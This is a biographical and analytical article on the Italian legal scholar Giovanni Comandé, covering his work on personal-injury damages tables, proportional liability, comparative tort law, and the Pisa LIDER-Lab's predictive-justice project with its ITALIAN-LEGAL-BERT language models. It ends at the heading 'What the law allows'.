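# Giovanni Comandé: Career and Work on Tort Law, Data and Artificial Intelligence

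## Who is Giovanni Comandé, and how did his career develop?

Giovanni Comandé is an Italian legal scholar and full professor of comparative private law at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, a public university in Pisa, where he founded the law laboratory LIDER-Lab. He first specialized in compensation for personal injury and has since written widely on personal data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). Injury law also applies to AI. When a medical AI system contributes to a wrong diagnosis, for example, a court has to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer pays the patient. Comandé had worked on the same question for ordinary medical errors long before he took up AI.

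The fullest account of his career is his own August 2024 CV, which the Sant'Anna School publishes. Government papers and other School pages confirm parts of it but contradict a few of its dates.

### The fields he works in

Private law governs relations between private parties, such as contracts and compensation for harm. Comparative private law is the study of how different legal systems govern those relations. Tort law, which Italians call civil liability, determines when someone who harms another must pay compensation.

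These rules differ a good deal from country to country. In *The Principles of European Civil Liability Law and the Common Law*, Herbots explains that the civil law of continental Europe starts from the general principle that causing any damage may give rise to a claim. The common law, which England and the United States share, has no such principle, only a set of separate torts, each with its own definition and conditions. European countries have harmonised little of this, as Kadner Graziano points out, so a victim's chances depend mostly on national law. Comparative lawyers work out how several legal systems would decide the same dispute. Comandé and his frequent co-author Luca Nocco did this in 2014 for the "hammock case", a dispute over a defective structure, which they examined under Italian law.

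The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, protects individuals when others process data about them and provides for the free movement of such data. According to the Italian government's *Relazione illustrativa*, it has applied directly in the member states since 25 May 2018, without needing a national law to implement it. People harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim compensation, which is familiar ground for a tort lawyer.

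### Training in Pisa, Harvard and Yale

Comandé entered the Sant'Anna School in 1988. The School was founded in 1987, according to *Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies*, a profile on the events platform b2match. It is small and charges no tuition. Its call for the 2026–27 academic year, *Everything begins with a choice* (2026), offers 78 places, 60 of them for students starting a first degree.

Undergraduate honours students at the Sant'Anna School also enrol at the University of Pisa and attend courses at both, according to the School's *Training project*. The School gives them a grant and free board, as well as its own seminars and laboratories. The School's *Honours Courses* explains that students win their places in a public competition and live together. Data Science PhD's *Giovanni Comandé*, a short biography from a doctoral programme on whose board he sits, describes him as a former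 "ordinary student" of the School, which is a literal translation of the Italian term for these honours students.

He graduated in law from the University of Pisa in 1992, with top marks and a prize for the best degree paper, according to his CV. A four-year grant from Sant'Anna supported his studies. He stayed at Sant'Anna for a doctorate in comparative private law, which he completed in 1996, again with top marks. His thesis won the Giovanni Spitali Foundation's award for the best doctoral thesis of 1995–1996. He remained there on a postdoctoral scholarship until 1998.

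Midway through his doctorate, he spent 1994–1995 at Harvard Law School in the United States on a scholarship from the University of Venice and earned an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree. His Harvard paper was *A Theory of Non-pecuniary Losses, Uncertainty and Its Solution*. Non-pecuniary loss is harm with no market price, such as pain or lost enjoyment of life. Courts can add up lost wages and hospital bills but have no such figures for pain, and he remained interested in how to value it for decades. From 1995 to 1997 he was a visiting researcher at Yale Law School, funded by Italy's National Research Council.

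Comandé wrote about both injury law and data protection from early in his career, according to the publication list in his CV. In 1993, before he left for Harvard, he published an article on non-pecuniary losses in the common law. The same year he published another on the automated processing of personal data, which compared a 1992 Spanish law with Italian bills and a proposed European directive. Far more of his early work was on injury law, however.

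### Posts in Pisa

From 1994 to 2001, Comandé taught under contract at Sant'Anna on a Jean Monnet chair, a teaching post that the EU funds for European studies. Its subject was human rights and remedies for personal injuries in European Community law. The School appointed him assistant and then associate professor of comparative law between 1999 and 2002, and full professor in 2002. He works in its Dirpolis Institute, which covers law, politics and development.

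Since 2018, according to the CV, he has also taught legal issues in data science in the informatics department of the University of Pisa. He sat on the scientific board of a doctorate in data science from 2019 to 2021, and then on the board of Italy's national doctorate in AI, which grew out of it. In September 2019 he became an affiliate of EMbeDS, the Sant'Anna School's programme in economics, management and data science, according to the School's announcement *We welcome Prof. Giovanni Comandé as an affiliate* (2019). A fair part of his teaching and supervision therefore now involves people who will build software rather than practise law.

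He is also a qualified lawyer who joined the Pisa bar in 1995 and the New York bar in 1997, according to his current profile at the Sant'Anna School. In Italy he is on the special list for university professors, which he describes in his CV as "non active in courts", and he calls his legal work counselling. Since 2011 he has been a mediator and board member of the Organismo Conciliazione Pisa, the mediation body at the city's court. A mediator helps the two sides reach a settlement but cannot impose one. Comandé also published pieces in 2011 on mediation in medical liability and in personal injury disputes.

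### Visiting posts

Comandé has held visiting professorships in five countries outside Italy. The table follows the dates in his CV.

| Institution | Country | Period |
|---|---|---|
| University of South Carolina School of Law | United States | Autumn 2000 |
| Wake Forest University School of Law | United States | Autumn 2003 |
| Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Israel | 2004 |
| Université Panthéon-Assas (Paris II) | France | 2007 |
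| Fordham School of Law | United States | 2012 |
| Université Laval | Canada | January–November 2013 |
| Washington and Lee School of Law | United States | Summer 2014 |
| Maastricht University | Netherlands | 2019–2021 |
| Université Laval | Canada | November 2019–November 2021 |

The Sant'Anna School's 2019 page differs from the later CV on several points. It dates the Hebrew University post to 2005, and nothing else in the record settles which year is right. It lists the Maastricht post as 2018 to 2020 and the second Laval post as 2019 to 2020. Those end years can only have been plans in 2019, so the later CV is the better guide to when he finished. The page may be more reliable on when he started at Maastricht, because it appeared while he held that post. The last two posts also overlap almost completely, so he cannot have lived continuously in both places.

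The sources also differ on his role at Yale. The School page lists Yale among his visiting professorships, with the years 1995 and 1997. According to the CV, he was a visiting researcher there on an Italian research scholarship and had not yet finished his doctorate when he arrived. The CV's version fits the rest of the chronology much better.

### The bodies he belongs to

Of the groups Comandé belongs to, the European Group on Tort Law is the closest to his own research. It dates from 1992 and brings together tort scholars from civil-law, common-law and mixed systems, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Principles of European Tort Law*. Its main product is the set of principles of the same name, which are model rules on liability for harm that no parliament has enacted. According to Kadner Graziano, who took no part in the drafting, they were the first common European rules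 on the subject proposed in the modern history of private law.

Comandé joined the Group in 1996, and the publisher's page for the principles, by Busnelli, Comandé and colleagues, lists him as one of the Italian members. The Group studied one element of tort law at a time, with national experts reporting on how their own systems handled it. According to his CV, Comandé wrote or co-wrote the Italian reports on wrongfulness (1998), causation (2000), and damages and strict liability (both 2001), most of them with Francesco Busnelli, and was still contributing in 2016, on product liability. He has also belonged to the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law in Vienna since 1998.

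The American Law Institute elected Comandé a member in 2009, according to the CV. The Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, best known for its Restatements, which set out American case law as ordered rules and which US courts often cite. Comandé has advised on its principles of information privacy, according to Data Science PhD. This is the only Institute project that his biographers single out, and it concerns data rather than injury.

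The European Law Institute is the younger counterpart, with a secretariat in Vienna. Its members draft model rules and comment on planned European legislation. The *ELI Members Day Book* traces one of the institute's two origins to a meeting of scholars in Brussels in October 2008, after more than a decade of discussion. Comandé has been a member since the institute was founded in 2011.

### Public appointments

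Comandé's first government role was in privacy law. Italy passed a general data protection law in 1996 and amended it with nine legislative decrees in seven years. The provisions came to overlap, and the government received a mandate to consolidate them. According to his CV, Comandé sat on the expert committee at the Presidency of the Italian Government that worked on the consolidated statute from 2001 to 2003. He had already published commentaries on several articles of the 1996 law. The result was the Italian government's *d.lgs. 30 giu. 2003 n. 196 Codice privacy* (2003), which opens with everyone's right to the protection of their personal data. The CV lists only his membership, so his contribution to the text is unknown.

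The Covid-19 appointment is much better documented. In March 2020 the minister for technological innovation, Paola Pisano, set up a task force to study how data and digital tools could help contain the epidemic. It had 74 unpaid experts in eight subgroups, according to the Italian Minister for Technological Innovation and Digitalization's *Task force Covid-19*. The founding decree, from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, lists Comandé among the ten members of the eighth subgroup, which dealt with the legal side of data management.

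The decree gave this group three jobs. It had to map the legal limits on sharing personal data among public bodies and between them and private companies. It had to prepare a strategy for protecting fundamental rights in the handling of such data, partly by comparing the approaches of other European countries. And it had to check whether the tools under review in two other subgroups, on remote care and on emergency technologies, were compatible with Italian law. The task force was assessing apps for monitoring the epidemic, among other things, so these checks were relevant to decisions that the government had to make within weeks. A separate panel of five, which did not include Comandé, made the final assessment of proposals.

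According to his CV, Comandé has been Italy's national representative for legal aspects in the 1+Million Genomes initiative since 2021. The initiative aims to provide secure access across Europe to genomic and related clinical data, as set out in B1MG's *Report of ELSI Stakeholder Meetings* (2022). The legal difficulty is considerable because a genome reveals facts about a person's health and relatives, and researchers want to use it across borders for purposes that nobody foresaw when the patient gave the sample. In the Italian part of the work, fourteen research institutions prepared a technical document for a national genomic strategy between December 2021 and June 2024, with funding from the Ministry of Health. Comandé was among the experts who wrote up the results in 2025.

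He has also been an outside evaluator for the European Commission, assessing international projects since 2016 and research ethics since 2017. In 2021 he joined a technical committee of Federsanità-ANCI, an Italian association of health authorities and municipalities.

### Since 2024

Comandé appears to have remained a full professor at the Sant'Anna School. His profile there, as of August 2026, still lists that post and mentions no new one. His directorship of LIDER-Lab ended in 2024, according to his CV. An earlier version of the profile, the Sant'Anna School's *Professore Ordinario*, lists him as the laboratory's "Founder and Director", while the current one lists him only as "Founder".

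However, the profile is weak evidence that nothing else has changed, because the School does not seem to update it often. Its list of his "main current projects" still includes two European projects that ended in 2023 and 2024, according to the dates in the CV. The Sant'Anna School's *Institutional appointments* (2025) reported that his institute got a new head in July 2025, Caterina Sganga, a colleague in his field. Two months earlier, Comandé was on the programme of a conference in Milan, Human Technopole's *Precision medicine through Genomics and Health Data in Italy* (2025), in a session with geneticists and an official from the Ministry of Health.

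## What did Comandé contribute to the law of personal injury?

From the early 1990s, Comandé worked on how courts should set compensation for injuries to health. He wanted Italian courts to start from a common damages table, based on the victim's age and degree of permanent disability, and then adjust the sum to the individual. Italy adopted a national table in 2025. He also wrote about who should pay when nobody can prove what caused the harm, and about how fundamental rights affect disputes between private parties.

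### Why the same injury had different prices

Under Article 2059 of the Civil Code, Italian law long allowed victims to recover for non-pecuniary loss only if the wrongdoer had broken the criminal law. Max-EuP's *Non-Pecuniary Loss*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, explains that the courts thought this protection too weak. Relying on the constitution, the courts developed *danno biologico*, which is injury to a person's physical or mental health, compensated whether or not the victim loses income. They placed it under Article 2043, the general rule on tort, which does not require a crime.

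A Rome court applied the idea in 1979, and the Corte di cassazione (1981), Italy's highest civil court, confirmed that people can be compensated for bodily injury in itself. The Rome court calculated the sum from the national average income, so a banker and a cleaner would receive the same amount for the same injury, but the court was still measuring health by earnings. Comandé's first notes on judgments, from 1992 and 1993, dealt with cases this left open, such as an injured pensioner with no wages to lose.

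When nobody can prove the exact amount of a loss, Article 1226 of the Code requires the judge to set a fair one. Many courts built their own tables for this from the average of their past awards, according to La Battaglia's training paper for judges, *La responsabilità extracontrattuale* (2024). Medical assessments varied too, because doctors convert an impairment into a percentage using published lists called *barèmes*, which can give quite different percentages for the same impairment. Two people with identical injuries could therefore receive different sums because their courts assigned different amounts to a percentage point, or because their doctors used different lists. Stravato, in *Equità e risarcimento del danno non patrimoniale*, describes the gaps between local tables as excessive.

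Comandé wrote about Milan's table in 1996 and Massa Carrara's in 1997. In 1998 he published a case comment whose title begins "No to the multiplication of tables".

Milan's table, first drawn up in 1995, gradually spread to other courts. In 2011 the Corte di cassazione made it the national standard. Judges could still depart from it, but they risked reversal if they awarded a disproportionate sum without giving good reasons. According to Insurance Trade, an Italian news service for insurers, the table's authority later weakened, mainly because it did not treat moral suffering as a separate loss. By 2019 Comandé was writing about Rome's bid to replace Milan.

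### How a damages table works

La Battaglia describes the calculation, which has four steps:

1. A medical expert states the victim's permanent disability as a percentage.
2. The table gives a euro value for each percentage point. This value rises with the disability, because each further loss falls on someone who is already worse off.
3. The court multiplies the percentage by the point value, and then by a coefficient that falls with age, because an older victim will probably live with the injury for fewer years.
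4. The judge may raise the result for unusual circumstances that the victim proves. Italian lawyers call this personalization.

Using illustrative figures of €3,000 per point and an age coefficient of 0.8, the standard award for a 40-year-old with a 20% disability is 20 × €3,000 × 0.8 = €48,000. Under the percentages Milan adopted in 2009, a judge could add up to 39% at this level of disability, for a maximum of €66,720. Only quite exceptional cases justify more. The Milan working group gives an amateur pianist with an injured finger as an example of an unusual circumstance.

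The Milan figures show how steeply the point value rises with the degree of disability. The 2018 edition includes a separate table for victims who die of an unrelated cause before the court decides. From the third year after the injury, each year of survival adds €1,891 for a 20% disability and €6,792 for a 40% one, so doubling the disability multiplies the yearly amount by about 3.6. For a victim with a 20% disability who survived five years, the award is €6,618 for the first two years plus €5,673 for the other three, or €12,291 before any personalization. The main table uses age as a proxy for the years the victim still has to live, but this one leaves age out because the court already knows how long the victim survived.

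### The case for a common table

As early as 1996, Comandé wrote an essay discussing trials of a *Tabellazione Indicativa Nazionale*, a national indicative table that gives judges a starting point but does not bind them. The essay's title sets out a tension, since people want to predict the cost of an injury beforehand, while a judge has to reach a fair sum afterwards.

In 1999 he described the issue in terms of "vertical" and "horizontal" justice. In writing on damages, horizontal equity usually means similar sums for similar injuries, and vertical equity means larger sums for more serious ones. A local table can achieve both within one court, but a country needs a common table to keep victims from receiving less because their case came before a court with a lower scale.

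In his book *Risarcimento del Danno alla Persona e Alternative Istituzionali* (1999), Comandé considered whether tort law is the right institution for dealing with injuries. Besides suing in tort, an accident victim may have insurance or a claim on public funds, and the state can try to prevent accidents through regulation or punishment. Comandé compared tort law, insurance, criminal sanctions and regulation again in an essay in English in 2000. That year he also wrote about public compensation for victims of crime, which he called a "jungle".

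He then took the argument to the United States, where juries usually set damages. "Towards a Global Model for Adjudicating Personal Injury Damages" (2005), a 129-page article in a Temple University law journal, aimed to bridge the European and American approaches. Comandé (2009), in *Doing away with inequality in loss of enjoyment of life*, started from the rise in awards for non-pecuniary loss on both sides of the Atlantic. As Shapiro and Rodriguez (2009) summarize it in *Scheduled damages and the American tort environment*, he proposed that American courts use data on earlier awards in the same jurisdiction to develop schedules based on the injury's severity and the victim's age.

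Comandé argues in *Doing Away with Inequality* that a schedule would not take the decision away from the jury, which would remain independent, and that guidelines would help a reviewing court consider the evidence behind a particular verdict. This seems fair, since without some reference figure a judge on appeal has little basis for deciding whether a sum for pain is too high. But a schedule built from past awards would also repeat their errors, and do so more consistently. If juries in one state have always awarded too little for a lost hand, the schedule will too.

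### Does a table ignore the individual?

The main objection to tables comes from the principle of full compensation, which requires the award to match the victim's whole loss and no more. Descheemaeker's *The Standardisation of Tort Damages* defines standardization as giving claimants the value of the loss an ordinary person would have suffered in their place, rather than the value of their own loss. On that definition, a table undercompensates anyone who suffers more from an injury than an ordinary person would.

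Comandé replied that a table and an individual award are compatible. He called a 1998 article "Uniform criteria, personalized compensation", and in 2007 he warned that only adjusting awards to the specific case prevents them from being derisory. In a 2016 essay on non-pecuniary damages, he went further and proposed a move "from Full to Personalized Compensation". He looked for help in neurocognitive research, the study of how the brain supports thought and feeling.

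Pain has no price for an award to match, which is a good reason to give up the word "full". The Italian scholar Salvi, whom La Battaglia cites, concludes that full compensation makes no sense for non-pecuniary loss. Brain research might one day show how much an injury affects a particular person, but somebody would still have to decide how many euros that is worth.

Others would limit personalization more. *How Much is Enough?* (2024), which draws on interviews with adjudicators in Belgium, Ireland, Italy and Sweden, argues that the rule of law and human dignity would make standard awards preferable even if perfect personalization were possible. Comandé also appealed to dignity, along with equal treatment, in a 2008 article on how courts should standardize awards, so the two positions partly overlap.

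Personalization, the last step in Comandé's approach, is difficult in practice. According to Maastricht University's *FullCompensation*, an EU-funded project found that when the instructions on personalization are unclear, adjudicators tend to consider different factors and attach sums to them without a clear rationale. The approach therefore depends on precise rules for this step, because vague ones bring back the inequality that the table removed.

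### The national table of 2025

Italy's national compensation table came into force on 5 March 2025, under presidential decree 12 of 13 January 2025. It covers permanent disabilities of 10% to 100% from road accidents and medical treatment, according to Insurance Trade's *Il risarcimento del danno grave alla persona nell'Rc auto e nell'Rc sanitaria* (2026). A ministry official traced its origins back about 19 years.

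Courts soon disagreed about older accidents. The Corte di cassazione (2026) considered whether judges had to keep using Milan's table for a road accident that happened before the new national table took effect. On 7 April 2026 it favoured the national table, Insurance Trade reports. Judges may apply that table indirectly to earlier injuries, and to injuries unrelated to roads or hospitals.

Much of this matches what Comandé had asked for. The table is national, the value of a point varies with severity and age, and the underlying statute lets judges increase compensation by up to 30% where the victim documents a significant effect on specific aspects of daily life and relationships. In 2011, when an earlier version was being prepared, he pointed out in a headline that it would apply "only" to road accidents. The 2026 judgment largely removes that limit. But the decree is law, unlike the table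 he discussed in the 1990s, which was indicative.

Italy also still has no official list that converts serious impairments into percentages, which is an old cause of inequality. Two doctors can assess the same injury differently, and applying the table then multiplies the difference. Comandé had worked on this problem too. In 2015 he helped write the Padova Charter, a set of guidelines, mostly by forensic doctors, on how to establish and evaluate personal injury.

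It would be wrong to credit Comandé with the table. Insurance Trade's account doesn't mention him. It describes the work of ministries, insurers, judges and above all Ivass, the insurance regulator, which collected evidence of market practice and proposed a model. His closest link to the table is that Ivass's predecessor funded the Observatory, his project on court awards, from 2005. The funding shows that the regulator was interested in his data, but not that it used them for the table.

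### Paying for uncertain harm

Courts use a damages table to value an injury, but the victim must first prove who caused it. This is often impossible, for example when a patient may have been likely to deteriorate anyway or when several chemicals can cause the same disease. Courts usually apply an all-or-nothing standard of proof in these cases, which can be unfair, according to the publisher's description of *Proportional Liability* (2013), a comparative volume to which Comandé and Luca Nocco contributed. Under proportional liability, a defendant pays in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm.

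Suppose there is a 30% probability that a hospital's error caused a patient's injury, and the damages are €100,000. Under an all-or-nothing rule that requires a probability above 50%, the patient gets nothing. Under proportional liability, the patient gets €30,000. If the probability is 60%, the patient gets the full €100,000 under the all-or-nothing rule but only €60,000 under proportional liability, so proportional liability does not help every victim.

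If the hospital makes the same error with 100 patients, with a 30% probability of causation in each case, it will cause about 30 injuries worth €3 million in total. Under the 50% rule it pays nothing, because no single patient can prove causation, so it has little financial reason to improve. Under proportional liability it pays each patient €30,000, which adds up to the same €3 million.

In two pieces published in 2013, Comandé and Nocco linked proportional liability to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. One title calls proportional liability "an Application of the Precautionary Principle", while the title of the chapter in the comparative volume, *Proportional Liability in Uncertain Settings*, puts the link as a question, "Is it Precautionary?"

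There are arguments both ways. A company that expects to pay for probable harm has a reason to act before anyone can prove causation, which is the aim of precaution. But proportional liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and it requires an estimate of probability. Precaution matters most for new risks, where experts cannot yet make that estimate. My 30% would then be a guess, and another expert might well say 10%.

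Comandé had come to this subject through insurance. From 2003 to 2005 he coordinated a national project on insurance and a precautionary approach to risk, with €194,000 from the Italian research ministry, according to his CV, published by the Sant'Anna School. In 2006 he edited a book on the instruments of precaution.

### Comparing Europe's rules

Much of Comandé's comparative work consists of reports that explain Italian law to foreign readers. Besides the reports on the basic elements of liability, he contributed to reports for the European Group on Tort Law on non-pecuniary loss (2001), compensation for personal injury (2003), contributory negligence and multiple wrongdoers (both 2004), fault (2005), and the liability of public authorities (2016). He also coordinated a project on children in tort law from 2003 to 2006, with €135,000 from the European Science Foundation. He and Nocco wrote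 its Italian chapters, one on children who cause harm and one on children who suffer it.

*The Borderlines of Tort Law in Italy*, by Amato and Comandé, deals with the line between tort and contract. This line matters a good deal for medical claims in Italy, and in 2017 Comandé and Nocco wrote about whether a health professional's liability falls under tort or contract.

His largest comparative project in private law was "Fundamental Rights and Private law in the European Union", which he directed with Gert Brüggemeier and Aurelia Colombi Ciacchi. It ran from 2002 to 2006 with €1.5 million from the EU, of which €262,000 went to the Sant'Anna unit. The CV of the legal scholar Banakas separately lists a European Commission grant for work on the same subject in those years.

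The project asked how fundamental rights affect relations between private parties. People usually think of these rights as limits on the state, which may not, for example, censor a newspaper or imprison someone without trial. It is less obvious what they require of an employer, a landlord or a careless driver. In the case of *danno biologico*, Italian judges used the constitution to decide what one private person owes another.

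Cambridge University Press published the results in two volumes in 2010. The first is a comparative overview, with 61 pages of comparative remarks by Comandé, and the second analyses selected types of case across national systems. He seems to have thought that the influence runs in both directions. In a 2008 essay he described European private law and constitutionalization as "co-determining" each other, so that judges in ordinary disputes over contracts and injuries also help decide what a fundamental right means.

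## What is LIDER-Lab, and how did it come to work with data and AI?

LIDER-Lab is the Sant'Anna School's laboratory for private law and regulation. Its name is short for Laboratorio Interdisciplinare Diritti e Regole, an interdisciplinary laboratory for rights and rules. The lab came to AI through its research on court awards for injuries, which its researchers had been studying since the mid-2000s. In 2019 they began to build software that could do some of the work of reading them.

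### Fields and leadership

The laboratory combines legal research with training and consulting, according to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Lider-Lab*, and works with the School's engineers, economists and life scientists. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *If Data Science puts itself at the service of law* (2021) lists six research fields: intellectual property, AI governance, privacy and data governance, health law, family law, and civil liability and insurance. LIDER-Lab's January 2026 notice, *Enabling Healthcare Innovation Through Legal Intelligence*, has a narrower list that includes AI governance, health data, medical devices and cybersecurity. LIDER-Lab published the notice to find partners in medical research, so the absence of family law doesn't mean that the laboratory has dropped it.

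Comandé directed the laboratory from 2004 to 2024, according to his CV. It is unclear who has led it since, because the School's pages on the laboratory and its members don't list a later director. They also don't list a co-director during his tenure. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Denise Amram* lists Amram, a comparative lawyer and frequent co-author of his, as coordinator of the Observatory and two of the laboratory's research lines, but not as director.

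Comandé also founded Smartlex, a spin-off company of the Sant'Anna School. An earlier version of his School profile, *Giovanni Comande'*, lists him as the company's president. The current profile lists him as its founder and general adviser on research and development, so he seems to have stepped back from running the company.

### From injury awards to court data

Comandé was writing about computers and injury awards a decade before he became director. He wrote a paper for a conference in Florence in December 1993 whose title translates as "The contribution of computing to the assessment of personal injury". It came out in 1995 in a volume called "Towards an integral legal expert system". That year he also published a chapter on computing, precedent and injury assessment.

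An expert system is a program that applies knowledge people have written down for it. In *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice*, Galli and Sartor describe two kinds that lawyers built. One applies explicit rules, for example on who qualifies for a social security benefit. The other stores past cases, each with a list of factors for and against the outcome, and looks for the cases most like a new one. Both need an expert to code the law or the cases by hand, which takes a long time and builds in the expert's own interpretation. Galli and Sartor conclude that neither kind had much success at predicting court decisions.

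Injury awards suit this better than most subjects because damages tables are already numerical. The difficult part is the judge's reasons for raising an award in a particular case, which are in the text of the judgment.

Over the next decade Comandé worked on collecting the data. In 2005 he published two pieces on an information system for serious permanent injuries. According to his Sant'Anna School CV, the Observatory started the same year with €400,000 from the insurance regulator. In a 2006 headline he called for "constant monitoring" of litigation, to check whether the compensation system was working. The laboratory also worked with health data, with a small project on the electronic circulation of medical records from 2008 to 2010. Comandé later co-wrote a survey of what patients and healthcare providers thought of such records.

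### The Predictive Justice project

On 2 September 2019 the School and the Genoa court signed an agreement to look for trends in how judges assess and compensate injuries. Minotti (2020) reports in *Giustizia "predittiva"*, a critical set of slides, that the agreement refers explicitly to machine learning and predictive justice. Predictive justice means using statistics or machine learning to find patterns in past judgments and estimate how courts may decide similar disputes. Injury, family and insurance law came first, but the agreement allowed the researchers to extend the work to all civil litigation.

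Comandé and Amram explained the plan in a written reply to the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, which Chiusi (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, quotes at length. It had five levels:

1. Researchers analyse judgments and case files by the Observatory's criteria, and extend those criteria to other kinds of dispute.
2. Machine learning produces tools that label legal texts and extract information from them.
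3. Algorithms look for trends in the results and predict decisions.
4. Further tools explain the criteria that the algorithms have found.
5. The team tries to describe legal argument abstractly enough to simplify all the other tasks.

Pisa's court joined in 2021, after the pandemic delayed it. Its president, Maria Giuliana Civinini, wanted lawyers and citizens to be able to estimate how a dispute might end. She also wanted judges to see their colleagues' decisions in aggregate, particularly on maintenance after divorce and on injury awards, where equal treatment is a constant concern. Comandé said then that the project was about "automating and generalizing an already developed methodology", the one used at the Observatory.

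Generalizing is probably the harder part. One of the three pilots dealt with alimony, where, as Comandé and Amram pointed out, statute fixes the questions but judges keep changing their answers. The other two were closer to Comandé's work on tort law. One covered awards for non-pecuniary loss in general, and the other covered awards for burnout, a condition doctors and lawyers still disagree on how to define.

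The two researchers also told AlgorithmWatch that several courts were joining, including Bologna and Pisa. Later accounts of the project list only Genoa and Pisa.

### How a judgment becomes searchable

A judgment contains names, addresses, medical details and sometimes the names of children, so the researchers have to deal with personal data before anything else. The project works on both pseudonymisation, which replaces these details with codes that someone with the key can reverse, and anonymisation, which is meant to be irreversible. In 2022 Comandé, Daniele Licari and a third co-author published a paper on using deep learning to anonymise Italian legal texts. Licari, a data scientist at EMbeDS, the School's data science programme, has co-written most of Comandé's technical work.

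The software then annotates the text by marking which passages contain the facts a party alleged, the facts the judge found proven, the judge's reasoning, the legal rules and the decision, according to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Predictive Justice on TG2 News Rai*. Annotation lets someone researching whiplash search only for judgments in which the court accepted that the injury happened. A search of ordinary text for "whiplash" returns every judgment containing the word, including those where the judge didn't believe the claimant.

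The semantic search engine matches passages by meaning, so a search for "whiplash" can find "neck sprain". Judges could use it to compare their colleagues' reasoning in similar cases, and lawyers could use it to find which facts affected the outcome. Citizens could look for judgments that reached different results on similar facts. Comandé had complained about unequal awards of this kind in the 1990s.

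He expected the effect on judges, policymakers and academics to be "disruptive", and assumed there would be fewer disputes and more settlements. That depends on how much the awards found for similar injuries vary. If they range from €40,000 to €48,000, the two sides have little to fight over, but if they range from €20,000 to €80,000, each side will pick the precedents that suit it.

### ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT

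To label judgments automatically, the team needed a language model that could handle legal Italian. Licari and Comandé presented one, ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT, in 2022 and published a longer article on a family of such models in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2024.

BERT is a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Greco and Tagarelli (2023) explain in *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence and law* how it learns. During training, the program hides some of the words in a text, and the model has to guess them from the words on both sides. In "the court orders the defendant to ___ the claimant", for instance, "compensate" is a good guess. Nobody has to label the text, so the model can learn from a huge amount of it. Developers then fine-tune the model for a specific task, such as spotting names, on a much smaller set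 of labelled examples.

The text used to train a general Italian model includes few judgments, and legal language has its own vocabulary and syntax. Licari and Comandé therefore trained an existing Italian BERT model further on Italian court decisions, using the same guessing exercise, before any fine-tuning. The new model did better than the general one on several legal tasks.

The original BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and most judgments are far longer. Software has to cut them into pieces, and may lose the connection between a fact on page two and the reasoning on page nine. In 2023 Comandé, Licari and colleagues published LEGAL-TransformerOverBERT, a model that labels the parts of a judgment. It adds a further layer on top of BERT's output for the individual pieces.

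This was good work for its time, but large language models have since overtaken it. Atzori (2025), in *Prove di giustizia predittiva in Italia*, reports an experiment at the University of Turin that ran models of BERT's generation on about 1,000 decisions of Italy's highest administrative court. They could recognise cases with similar facts and predict outcomes, with at best 71% accuracy, but they couldn't summarise a judgment. Large language models could, and they did considerably better overall. Atzori's account doesn't include ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT, so the comparison is indirect. A small model may still be the sensible choice for pseudonymisation, because a court can run it on its own computers without sending unredacted files elsewhere.

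### Do courts use it?

There is no good evidence that Italian courts use AI. Galli and Sartor wrote in 2023 that the courts made no actual use of it, although many projects were at the pilot stage. They called the Pisa project's techniques more advanced than those of the Bari and Brescia courts, whose "predictive" services relied on summaries and classifications without AI.

Atzori's November 2025 review of the Italian projects is harsher. He found that Predictive Justice had produced no significant results, that nobody had updated its platform, and that no related publication had appeared after 2022. The last point is too severe, because Comandé's CV lists papers by the team from 2023 and 2024. But those papers are about language tools, and none has a title that suggests a test with judges.

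Atzori also doubts that most such projects predict anything. He relies on a distinction by Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols between forecasting a decision and classifying one that already exists. A judge who writes up the facts already knows who will win, and the wording tends to reveal the outcome. "Predicting" the outcome from that text is much easier than advising a client before the trial, as a lawyer has to do. In a later survey of 171 studies, only 12 were real forecasts.

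The Pisa researchers planned to avoid this problem by analysing judgments together with the case files, which contain the parties' submissions from before the judge decides anything. But the same files made the Genoa agreement controversial. Minotti objected that it allowed a complete copy of the court's register, with the parties' files and the expert reports, and that the School, not the court, would then remove the personal data. A database of judgments alone would be safer for the people in it, but the researchers would learn much less from it about how cases turn out.

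### Objections and answers

Critics of predictive justice worry most about conformity. The French jurist Antoine Garapon describes a herd effect, in which a judge with little time sees what most colleagues decided and does the same. Minotti says such a system could make judges lazy.

The laboratory says on its website, in a passage quoted by Atzori, that technology should assist human decision-makers and not replace them, although some "simple and repetitive" cases could benefit from some automation. Licari has said the aim is to show where consistent interpretation ends and unpredictable justice begins. Comandé had taken much the same position on damages schedules for American juries.

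This only partly answers the objection, because a judge can be free to disagree and still never do it. That may not matter much for injury awards, since the purpose of comparing them is to make awards in similar cases more alike. It matters more for alimony, where the law could not have changed as it has if judges had always followed the majority. Galli and Sartor point out that any collection of precedents has this effect, even on paper, and suggest that a system should show minority lines of reasoning as well as the most likely result. Showing both seems a better safeguard than telling judges to stay independent.

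A model that learns from past judgments will repeat their bias, as will a schedule built from past awards. Comandé and Amram answer that the algorithm can reveal such tendencies, though this requires someone to look for them. A search for cases with similar facts but different outcomes might show that one court awards women less for the same scar. The prediction tool would learn the same pattern and present the lower figure as the likely award. The same data can therefore help to correct a bias or entrench it, depending on which tool the judge uses.

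A judge also has to justify a decision, and a model's estimate that a claim has an 80% chance of winning doesn't do that. The project's fourth level, the explanation tools, is meant to address this. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Predictive Justice* lists explaining the reasoning behind each decision to different kinds of user among the project's main challenges. This is hard because a program can show which words most influenced its prediction, but words associated with winning a case are not necessarily the legal grounds for winning it.

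Minotti also raises the problem that the data could be used to profile individual judges. Lawyers would then study the judge as closely as the case. The project's published aims cover the privacy of the parties but barely address the profiling of judges.

### What the law allows

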